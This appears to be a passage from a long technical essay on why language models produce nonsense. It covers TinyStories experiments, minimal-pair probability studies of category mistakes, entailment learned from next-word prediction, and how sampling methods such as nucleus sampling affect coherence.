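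Eldan and Li wanted to know why small models write so badly. The smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, can rarely keep a text consistent for more than a few words. English itself may be too complicated for a network of that size, or the network may be able to handle English but not the range of facts and subjects on the web. A corpus with ordinary grammar and reasoning but far fewer subjects could help decide between these explanations.

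### Writing for three-year-olds

A model asked repeatedly for children's stories writes very repetitive ones, even at a high temperature. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know, sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, they drew one word of each kind at random and told the model to use all three. They also added random requirements, such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and asked for a dialogue and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down.

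In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence in the corpus. The phrase "once upon a time" appears in 59 per cent of its stories.

Children's stories also allow much that would be a category mistake elsewhere. Eldan and Li's test prompts include a pumpkin that is sad because it can't move and a bus that is jealous of a car. Experiments with this corpus are therefore little help in studying category mistakes. They are a much better test of incoherence, since the events in a children's story still have to fit together.

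### Grammar first, then consistency

The models had between about 1 million and 80 million parameters. They differed in hidden size (how many numbers the network uses to represent each token) and number of layers (how many times it updates those numbers).

To grade the models, Eldan and Li prepared about 50 story openings by hand, most of which end mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times, sampling at temperature 1. GPT-4 then marked the completions as if a pupil had written them, with up to ten points each for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives the average marks for the eight-layer models and for two OpenAI models for comparison.

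| Model | Loss on unseen stories | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size 64 | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| Hidden size 128 | 1.65 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Hidden size 256 | 1.38 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Hidden size 512 | 1.20 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| Hidden size 768 | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| Hidden size 1024 | 1.20 | 8.25 | 8.92 | 7.13 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
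| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The smallest model in the table scores 70 per cent as high as GPT-4 for grammar, but only 45 per cent as high for consistency. Doubling the hidden size from 64 to 128 adds 1.1 points for grammar and 2.7 for consistency. Eldan and Li say consistency "emerges" at this step. They also report that the grammar score levels off earlier in training than the other two scores.

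Models that predicted text better, as measured by their loss, also scored higher for consistency, apart from small differences among the largest models. In theory a model can predict text well and still write nonsense, as the mixture of good text and noise does, but that doesn't seem to have happened in this experiment.

Extra layers also helped consistency more than grammar. At a hidden size of 1024, going from one layer to eight raised the grammar mark by 0.5 and the consistency mark by 1.5. This comparison is a little unfair, because consistency marks vary more to begin with. On Eldan and Li's rescaled scores, where the worst model gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1, the same change raised consistency nearly twice as much as grammar. But at a hidden size of 768, the two rescaled gains were almost equal, 0.29 for grammar and 0.28 for consistency. Depth probably matters more for consistency, but the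 evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw marks.

The inner workings of a one-layer model suggest why grammar comes first. It has components called attention heads, which select the earlier words that bear on the next one. Eldan and Li found that some heads always looked back a fixed distance, while others picked out words by their meaning, such as "banana" or a character's name. The fixed-distance heads are usually enough for choosing "the" or "and", which depend on nearby words. Mentioning the right object or character may require a word from several sentences earlier.

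These models give some support to Wolfram's guess that a network can learn to write sentences that make sense in the same way it learns grammar. But making sense required a bigger network than grammar did, even with a vocabulary of 1,500 words.

### Soup, cats and dogs

In one prompt, Tom has made a pot of soup and gives some to his friend Jane. She tastes it and makes a face, and the prompt ends with "The soup is". Eldan and Li gave this prompt to GPT-2 XL, the full-size GPT-2, and to a model with 28 million parameters trained on the stories.

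In the version by GPT-2 XL, which is more than 50 times as large as the small model, the soup is too old. Tom tells Jane that soup should be "fresh like your daughter", she cries for more, and he sends her away because he likes his soup "old and fresh". In the small model's version, the soup is too bitter. Tom apologises and finds some bread and cheese, and Jane thanks him. The small model's story is dull, but everything in it follows from what came before. GPT-2 XL's sentences are just as grammatical, and most of them would make sense in some other story, but they don't fit together in this one.

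The comparison gave the small model an advantage, though, because it used a kind of text that made up all of that model's training data but only a tiny part of GPT-2 XL's.

Another prompt shows where models trained on the stories go wrong. Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother has refused to let her have a dog, "so instead she asked". Larger models, with 28 and 33 million parameters, had her ask her father for a cat. A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote "her mom if she could have a dog". The grammar is faultless, but she has just asked her mother that, so the word "instead" makes no sense. (A model with 8.3 million parameters had her ask her father for a dog. Eldan and Li intended the prompt as a test of elimination, with a cat as the remaining option, but plenty of children would try the other parent.)

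Other failures are more obvious. When Ben says that cake is better than ice cream, a two-layer model with 33 million parameters has Lily reply that "ice cream is better than ice cream". A one-layer model with 21 million parameters has Jack introduce himself as Jane. It also has a girl who dislikes swimming say that she doesn't want to swim and wants "to stay in the water".

In the examples from eight-layer models, such failures become rarer as the models get larger. The one-layer model got some factual prompts right but none of those that required keeping track of context, while models with a hidden size of 64 showed the opposite pattern. Eldan and Li conclude that a network needs a large hidden size to store facts and many layers to follow a story.

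All these models learned from the same stories with the same loss, but the two-layer model still compared ice cream with itself. Coherent training text is therefore not enough to produce coherent output.

### How far to trust the samples and the marks

Eldan and Li produced most of the completions they print at temperature zero, so that others could reproduce them. The soup story is therefore only one of the many stories the model could have written. They note that the zero-temperature completions of the pumpkin prompt mostly begin similarly, with a little girl coming along. At a temperature of 0.8, a friendly bird came along instead. Quality seemed slightly lower at this temperature, but they didn't investigate this further.

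The model wrote "Ice cream is better than ice cream" at temperature zero, which means it took the most probable token at every step. This is stronger evidence of failure than a meaningless sentence sampled at random, which may just be bad luck because softmax gives every token some probability.

The marks in the table come from temperature 1, so they don't have this limitation. But they are averages, and the same average can come from very different rates of nonsense. The best consistency mark, 9.34, could mean that nearly every story had a small flaw, or that 93 per cent of the stories got 10 and the other 7 per cent got 1. A story can also lose marks without containing nonsense. In one example, GPT-4 gave a sensible story about a storm 7 out of 10 for consistency, partly because the story made too little use of some shiny decorations from the opening.

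GPT-4 can also miss obvious nonsense. In another prompt, Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger sees that she is stuck. The one-layer model wrote that "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy", and GPT-4 gave this 7 out of 10 for consistency. A two-layer model wrote that Lucy climbed back down the ladder, even though it had fallen, and GPT-4 gave that only 4.

Models that grade text may also have a more general bias towards safe, conservative answers. *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that they tend to give such answers high coherence scores and give lower scores to answers that are unusual but coherent. This would favour a model that always writes about children being nice to each other. Instead of averaging the scores, the study counted the answers that two different models both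 rated below 6 out of 10, which is also much closer to measuring how often a model writes nonsense.

None of this is likely to overturn the main result, because the gap between 4.45 and 9.34 is large and anyone can see the difference by reading the stories. Smaller gaps, such as the one between 8.92 and 9.34, deserve less trust.

### Simple words or few patterns?

The stories are coherent, but they also have simple words, short sentences and a narrow range of plots. Any of these traits might explain why small models do so well on them. *BERTtime Stories* (2024), an entry in the BabyLM challenge for training models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, credits the quality of the corpus, but also suggests that the variety of large datasets makes learning harder for small models. The original experiment can't separate these two explanations.

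Most of the later corpora built the same way can't separate them either. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) contains three million moral fables. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) has stories in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 Indic languages. All three are also collections of short machine-written stories that are simple or built from templates.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, changed one factor at a time. They used an open model, Llama 3.1, to write LlamaTales-Jr, a corpus in the style of TinyStories. For a second corpus, LlamaTales-GRE, they kept the template but asked for stories for college graduates and replaced the child's vocabulary with preparation words for the GRE, an American graduate entrance exam. A third corpus, FineWeb-Edu, consists of heavily filtered web pages. Each corpus has about a billion tokens. A larger Llama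 model rated samples for readability and coherence on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Corpus | Readability | Coherence | Different four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 92.6 | 90.1 | 88 million |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 92.7 | 89.5 | 110 million |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 64.8 | 94.4 | 161 million |
| FineWeb-Edu | 68.2 | 77.4 | 574 million |

They trained models with between 262,000 and 33 million parameters on each corpus and had them continue unseen texts from the same source. The models didn't need simple language to write coherently. The 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-GRE continued that kind of story about as coherently as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also learned faster than the models trained on children's stories, passing a coherence score of 85 after one pass through its corpus. The experiments used truncation, so these results are little evidence about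 the rare tokens.

FineWeb-Edu is about as hard to read as LlamaTales-GRE, yet small models trained on it did much worse. This might be because the web pages are themselves less coherent, so Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of each model's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio was close to 1 for the machine-written stories, meaning the models wrote about as coherently as their training text, but well below 1 for the web pages. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the web pages, which contain several times as many different token sequences for a small network to learn.

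It is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

The four corpora fall into two groups, machine-written and web. Variety makes little difference within the machine-written group, where LlamaTales-GRE has nearly twice as many four-token sequences as TinyStories and models learned it at least as well. The two groups also differ in who wrote them, and dividing by the coherence of the corpus is only a rough correction, since a little incoherent training text might do disproportionate harm. A better test would need a broad but coherent corpus and a narrow but incoherent one, such as children's stories with their sentences shuffled.

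Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, held the content roughly constant instead. They had a model rewrite human texts in shorter sentences and simpler words, then trained networks with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the originals or the rewritten versions. The gap in predictive accuracy between small and large networks was much narrower on the simpler texts. This doesn't contradict Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, because the simpler texts probably also have less varied phrasing, and predicting a text well is a different test from writing a coherent one.

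SimpleStories, a corpus built by Finke and colleagues, is only weak evidence against the idea that small models write coherently because their training stories vary little. Its two million English stories use simple language, but the prompts varied the theme, topic, style and even the first letter. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7 per cent of the stories, though the corpus is still far narrower than the web. Models trained on it scored higher for coherence than a TinyStories model about twice the size of the largest of them, and nearly the same for grammar. But Finke and colleagues had also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer alone raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 when the corpus and network design were held fixed, so the stories may have contributed little or nothing to the higher scores.

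On balance, the evidence suggests that such small models can write coherently mainly because their training text contains a limited range of patterns. A narrow corpus gives a network less to learn, so a small network is more likely to have enough capacity for it. The evidence is clearly against simple vocabulary as the main reason. Coherent training text probably helps too, but no experiment here isolates its effect, and it clearly isn't enough on its own.

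### Outside the storybook

Eldan and Li also checked whether their models were just copying the training stories. They cut off 100 of these stories after about 40 per cent and had the models finish them. The new endings shared few word pairs with the originals, and most of their sequences of four or five tokens appeared nowhere in the corpus. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick likewise found many new sequences in their models' output. Eldan and Li couldn't rule out subtler copying, in which a model reuses a plot and changes all the details.

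The models recombine what they have read, but only in contexts similar to their training text. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave their models openings from a different corpus, coherence dropped sharply. Even the models trained on LlamaTales-GRE did badly on openings from LlamaTales-Jr, although the same Llama model had written both corpora from nearly the same template. The main exception was between TinyStories and LlamaTales-Jr, which are almost the same kind of text. The openings were as coherent as the ones the models had trained on, so coherence dropped because the context was unfamiliar, as with the championship Othello network. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't try training on a mixture of corpora, which might have made the models less fragile.

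## The probabilities that models give to sensible and nonsensical sentences

Researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to any sentence, such as Wolfram's about the electrons, even if the sentence never appears in the model's generated stories. These calculations show that base models nearly always give a typical, sensible sentence a higher probability than a nonsensical version of it. But when the sensible sentence describes something unusual, the models often give a higher probability to nonsense that stays on topic.

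### Scoring sentences in pairs

A sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are, as well as on whether it makes sense, so a long sensible sentence can easily be less probable than a short silly one. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither length nor word frequency can explain a difference in their probabilities. Researchers add up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each sentence and count the model as correct if the sensible sentence has the higher total. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

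Accuracy on such pairs doesn't determine the nonsense rate, which depends on the total probability of all nonsensical sentences, and there are far more of those than sensible ones. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, report an average probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ for simple sentences such as "The guest threw the pot to the lady". Suppose a model could write only the following sentences:

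| Kind of sentence | How many | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.2 |
| Nonsensical | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.8 |

This model makes every sensible sentence 100 times as probable as every nonsensical one, so it would get every minimal pair right. But it would write nonsense 80 per cent of the time, because there are 400 nonsensical sentences for each sensible one. If each sensible sentence were 100,000 times as probable as each nonsensical one, the model would still get every pair right, but it would write nonsense only 0.4 per cent of the time.

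Failing a pair may not matter much either. If a nonsensical sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁴ and its sensible partner 10⁻²⁶, the model fails, but nobody will ever see it write either sentence. Kalai and colleagues could derive a minimum error rate from their Is-It-Valid test because it applies one threshold to every text, whereas a minimal-pair test compares each sentence only with its partner.

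Minimal pairs are much better for finding out what affects a model's probabilities. By changing one word at a time, a researcher can separate the effects of grammar, sense and familiarity.

### Grammar without sense

The dispute over statistical models and Chomsky's sentence about green ideas was originally about grammar. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) count a 2000 paper by Pereira among the replies to Chomsky's view that probability can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The first systematic experiments on meaningless sentences, by the researchers' own account, came in 2018 with *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They tested whether the networks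 could make words agree in number across a distance. In "The girl the boys like", for example, the next verb must be "is" rather than "are", even though the plural "boys" is closer.

The researchers took real sentences in which at least three tokens separated two words that had to agree. They made nonsense versions by replacing each content word, such as a noun, verb or adjective, with a random word of the same grammatical kind. One sentence about the case for marriage equality became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network passed if it gave the correct form, "finds", a higher probability than "find".

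| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense versions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% |

Meaning evidently helps the networks, since their accuracy fell in every language when the sentences were nonsensical. But people did worse on nonsense too. Italian speakers who chose between the singular and plural forms scored 94.5 per cent on the original sentences and 88.4 per cent on the nonsensical ones, only two or three points above the networks' scores.

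So even these small networks had learned grammar that works largely independently of meaning. That is a good answer to Chomsky, but it gives no reason to expect that a model that has mastered grammar will avoid nonsense.

Li and Kim found a similar separation inside more recent models. They examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal activations for a set of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. The probe classifies a new sentence by which average its activations are closer to.

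They then tested the probes on grammatical sentences whose verbs had the wrong kind of subject or object. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.06 percentage points, and about 90 per cent of the probes that had worked on a set of plausible sentences also worked on the matching implausible set. If the activations reflected only that something was odd, the probes should have failed, because grammatical nonsense would have looked much like bad grammar.

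The probes weren't just detecting improbable sentences either. Li and Kim built some probes from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones, which should have made any probe that relied on probability inaccurate. But accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

These probes are crude, though. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67 per cent on English, where guessing gives 50, so a drop of one point is about a seventeenth of their advantage over guessing. Li and Kim also built probes from sentences that differed in plausibility, truth or how easy they are to picture, including material from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of the difference between impossible and inconceivable events. About 11 per cent of these probes could also detect bad grammar, compared with 56 per cent of probes built from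 individual sets of grammatical errors. Grammar and sense therefore overlap somewhat in these networks, but they are separate enough that good grammar in a model's output is poor evidence of sense.

### From common sense to laptops that buy teachers

The common-sense test that Summers-Stay cited against GPT-2 is almost seven years old. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the early models GPT, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on seven benchmarks. They also linked some questions so that a model that got one right should get the other right too. The models were often inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned common sense only at a surface level. But they also found that predicting words is an effective way to learn common sense, which doesn't fit well with blaming the training objective.

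*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested later models and controlled for clues in the wording that might give away the answer. Neither bigger models nor a few worked examples in the prompt brought performance up to human level. That result is also old now, and both studies mainly test whether models can tell plausible claims from implausible ones. As with the air conditioners, a model can fail such a test without giving much probability to nonsense.

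Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) examined category mistakes more directly in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, and compared the results with human ratings of the same sentences. The table gives the range for the three base models.

| Sensible or likely version | Other version | Base models | People |
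|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 71–82% | 95% |

Only the sentence about a laptop buying a teacher is a category mistake, since a boy could tutor his nanny and an actor could win a battle. The models therefore did best on the distinction that matters most here, between possible and impossible events, and worst on sentences that are merely unlikely. They still gave the impossible version a higher probability in between 3 and 7 per cent of the pairs, whereas people, on average, never rated it higher.

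Kauf and colleagues also tested versions of the three models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. These were no more accurate on the impossible pairs, at 93 or 94 per cent, and Mistral's accuracy on pairs like the nanny and the boy fell from 82 to 73 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that models learn to tell sense from nonsense in post-training. But people use tuned models in conversation, and the probability a model gives to an isolated sentence may not reliably predict what it writes in reply to a question.

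Asking the models directly gave much less consistent results. Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing on any of the prompts. The tuned Mistral chose the more plausible of two sentences 84 per cent of the time in the nanny set, but scored 50 per cent with a differently worded prompt that showed one sentence at a time. A model can therefore give nonsense a low probability and still fail to identify it as nonsense when asked.

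### A girl with a beak

In another experiment, Kauf and colleagues used 100 sets of sentences to test how context affects the probabilities. For example, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is absurd after "Anna was definitely a very cute child" but makes sense after a sentence saying that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween.

In 97 to 99 per cent of the sets, each of the three base models gave the crucial word a higher probability after the context that fitted it, such as "beak" after the sentence about the costume rather than the one about the cute child. When Kauf and colleagues compared the probabilities of the whole target sentence instead, the figure was only 76 to 79 per cent.

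The discrepancy comes from the words that follow "beak". Something with a beak may well have a bright yellow tail, so once "beak" appears, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict, whatever came before. Sometimes the models even gave these later words a higher probability after the cute child than after the costume. Kauf and colleagues describe this as a tendency to "re-balance" after an unexpected word.

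This suggests how a neural network might continue after its own mistake. The 5-gram model described earlier broke down into unrelated fragments after a single bad word, but these networks would be more likely to continue fluently about the girl's feathers. The text would build on the mistake, and no later drop in probability would mark it. This prediction is based on scores for sentences that researchers wrote, not on generated text.

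The result also matters for interpreting other studies, because a test that scores whole sentences can understate how much a model lowers the probability of the nonsensical word itself if many words follow it.

### Impossible but on topic

The laptop pairs have a weakness. "The teacher bought the laptop" isn't only possible but also familiar, so a model could choose it because teachers often buy things, without any grasp of what laptops can't do. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated these explanations. One of their openings is "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", which they completed in five ways:

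- "doctor" is possible and typical.
- "patient" is possible but unusual, and related to the topic.
- "guest" is possible but unusual, and unrelated to the topic.
- "medication" is impossible but related to the topic.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated to the topic.

They used 154 such openings in English and tested base models from ten families, with up to 14 billion parameters. A model was right if it gave the possible sentence more probability than the impossible one. The crucial word comes last, so there are no later words to complicate the result, as there were in the experiment with the beak.

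| Possible ending | Impossible ending | All models | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% | 97% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% | 31% |

When the possible ending was typical, the models did about as well as those in Kauf and colleagues' experiment. When the possible ending was unusual and unrelated, and the impossible one was related, every model did worse than chance. Michaelov and colleagues found the same pattern in Mandarin, where accuracy on the hardest comparison was between 22 and 50 per cent. In their statistical analysis of the English results, relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected accuracy separately.

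Larger models didn't do better on the hardest pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which come in ten sizes and were all trained on the same text, from the start of training to the end. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, finished at 30 per cent. The largest, with 12 billion, finished at 29 per cent, down from 46 per cent before training. On the easiest pairs, the smallest model reached 76 per cent and the largest 100 per cent.

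Michaelov and colleagues think that training on more data may make the problem worse. This is a guess about much larger models, based on fairly small ones that were all released in 2024 or earlier. It would be easy to check if developers published the probabilities, but Kauf and colleagues point out that access to these is becoming restricted for newer models.

Larger models probably did no better because training hardly affects words that are already very improbable. Presumably neither "guest" nor "medication" ever followed that opening in the training text, so a model gains almost nothing by ranking the two correctly. It gains much more by expecting words that suit the topic, because the next word usually does. Michaelov and colleagues likewise regard relatedness as a useful cue that sometimes misleads.

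People use this cue too. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment with a story in which someone gets into an art museum "after waiting in a long". Readers expect "line" next and are equally unlikely to suggest "painting" or "toothbrush". Yet measurements taken while they read show that they anticipate "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush". A person can partly expect a word without ever saying it, whereas a language model under full sampling chooses its words using the same probabilities that represent its expectations.

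### Is there a rule about who can discover things?

The hardest pairs are evidence against the simplest version of Wolfram's guess that models have learned rules for meaningful language. A rule that only living things make discoveries would exclude "medication" and "stamp" equally and allow "guest", whatever the topic. The models' probabilities don't follow such a rule consistently. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, reports a related problem from experiments first published in 2021. He found that systems built on language models were inconsistent between their judgments about specific words and their judgments about the more general categories to which those words belong.

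But the probabilities may not reveal everything a network has learned. Li and Kim found that for some kinds of grammatical error, probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's own probabilities did. Similarly, a network might represent the fact that medications can't discover things, but the topic of the sentence might affect its prediction of the next word more than that fact does. The pair scores can't show whether a network lacks a rule or has learned one that other cues outweigh.

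Some of the impossible sentences may make sense when read another way. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake", another example from the study, might describe where somebody left the ticket, and many sentences of this kind can also be read figuratively. The researchers who first wrote the English sentences tried to avoid such readings, and their human raters did find the impossible sentences less plausible than the possible ones. Every impossible sentence also has a lifeless thing doing what only a living thing can do, so the results may not apply to other category mistakes, such as calling a number blue.

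An earlier experiment, which Michaelov and colleagues summarise, gave a more favourable result. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are unusual but would work, and water wouldn't. The experimenters chose workable and unworkable endings that were about equally related to the rest of the sentence. On average, GPT-3 gave the workable endings more probability than the unworkable ones, although the older BERT and RoBERTa didn't do so consistently. So a model's probabilities can reflect what is physically possible, even when it is unusual, provided the impossible word isn't more closely related to the topic.

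A model can fail this comparison and still rarely write that a medication had discovered a cure. If it gives "medication" a probability of one in 100,000 and "guest" one in a million, it fails, but it would write "medication" only about once in 100,000 attempts. The results do suggest that when a model writes nonsense, the nonsense should usually be on topic, because "medication" is likelier than "stamp". The stories about Lily and Lucy fit this expectation. Ice cream that is better than ice cream is absurd, but the conversation was about ice cream.

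### What people leave unsaid

There is also a theoretical argument that predicting text well requires learning something about meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Lorries carry gravel" entails "Lorries carry something". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that if a model has learned its text distribution perfectly, one can use its probabilities to work out which sentences entail which.

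The proof by Merrill and colleagues assumes that the text comes from speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. Such speakers don't waste words. Someone who has just said that lorries carry gravel won't add that lorries carry something, because the listener already knows. The reverse order is fine, because the gravel is new information. In outline, an entailed sentence should therefore be surprisingly rare straight after the sentence that entails it, and a perfect predictor would have to reproduce this pattern. Merrill and colleagues also trained a model on text from artificial speakers of this kind and recovered entailments from its predictions.

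In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on ordinary language models and natural sentences. Across many models and datasets, the test identified entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, but it worked in the opposite direction from the theory. In the simplified example, the redundant sentence would be more expected after the first one, not less. Merrill and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that people avoid redundancy. In their writing, people repeat themselves for emphasis, restate a point to explain it and spell out conclusions that already follow.

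The test is good evidence that models learn something about how meanings are related just by predicting text. This counts against Summers-Stay's picture of a model that can't learn what to avoid. But it is weaker support for Wolfram's conclusion than it might seem. Entailment holds between sentences that already mean something, so a model could track it fairly well and still give some probability to sentences that mean nothing.

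The reversal shows that the link between meaning and probability is indirect. The same logical relation makes a sentence less probable if writers avoid repetition and more probable if they don't. Probability measures what people are likely to write next, which depends only partly on what makes sense. Kauf and colleagues note that people also tend to report what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. A sentence can be rare because it is nonsense, because it is too obvious to be worth writing or, like the one about the dentist's doorknobs, because nobody has had a reason to write it.

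Probability therefore matches sense quite well among likely sentences but poorly among unlikely ones. The models tested almost always gave a typical continuation more probability than an impossible one, and models write typical continuations most of the time. Among rare continuations, nonsensical ones often get more probability than sensible ones, so no single cut-off can separate the two. In most of the hardest pairs, any cut-off strict enough to exclude the nonsensical continuation would also exclude the sensible one.

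## What models write, and how the sampling method changes it

People who generate text with a language model usually apply a probability cut-off. No cut-off cleanly separates sense from nonsense, but applying one changes the output a lot. From the same opening, GPT-2 can repeat one phrase over and over, drift into gibberish or write something like an ordinary news report, depending only on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Any count of nonsense in generated text therefore depends on both the model and the sampling method.

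### Four ways to pick the next word

Suppose a model is continuing "The lorry carried" and assigns all its probability to five words, the last two of which make no sense.

| Next word | Full sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k (k = 2) | Nucleus (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravel | 50% | 73.5% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| sand | 25% | 18.4% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| furniture | 15% | 6.6% | 0 | 16.7% |
| theories | 6% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
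| Thursday | 4% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

Full sampling uses the probabilities as they are, so it produces nonsense one time in ten. Temperature sampling divides every token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, this amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which cuts the nonsense to about 1.5 per cent.

The last two methods are forms of truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this example, top-k also removes "furniture", even though that word would make sense.

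A larger k would include "furniture", but no single k suits every context. According to Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", whereas thousands of words could reasonably follow "The". A k of 40 keeps too many tokens in the first case and far too few in the second. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to solve this problem, since the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context.

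A program can also choose tokens without any randomness. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the same as a temperature of zero. Beam search extends several unfinished texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones, to look for a text that is more probable as a whole.

### Loops and gibberish

Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for a model's most probable text can produce repetition, even when the model has learned from human writing. They gave GPT-2 Large, with 762 million parameters, a story opening that OpenAI had made famous, about a scientist who discovers English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, began sensibly with a study by researchers from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeated the university's name until the sample ended. With full sampling, the model described the unicorns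 as cattle that speak a "beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

They then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, starting from the openings of real web pages. The table gives some of their results.

| Method | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
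| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely words. A text counts as stuck if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

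A language model assigns human writing a far lower probability per token than the text beam search produces. People keep choosing words that a reader couldn't have predicted, because there would be little point in writing what the reader already expects. For nearly all the phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, each repetition also made the next one more probable, so a loop tends to continue once it starts.

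The sentence repeated in a loop may be meaningful and free of category mistakes, but the text as a whole is incoherent. Chance plays no part here, so the random choice of a bad word can't be the only cause of incoherent text.

Holtzman and colleagues thought larger models probably wouldn't solve the problem under the usual training objective. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice's principles require, and that a model predicting one word at a time has trouble capturing this. Their forecast has held up only partly, since Finlayson, Koller and colleagues wrote four years later, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), that modern models suffer less from the problems of greedy decoding. The appeal to Grice also looks weaker now that Merrill and colleagues have found that people often state the obvious.

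Full sampling fails for a different reason. If a model matched human writing exactly, its own samples would have about the same perplexity as human text. GPT-2's samples had a perplexity of nearly 23, against 12 for the human texts, which means that GPT-2 gave the tokens in its own samples lower probabilities, on average, than those in the human texts. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a small probability, whose total probability is too high. If the tail makes up 5 per cent of the probability, full sampling draws from it about ten times in a 200-token passage.

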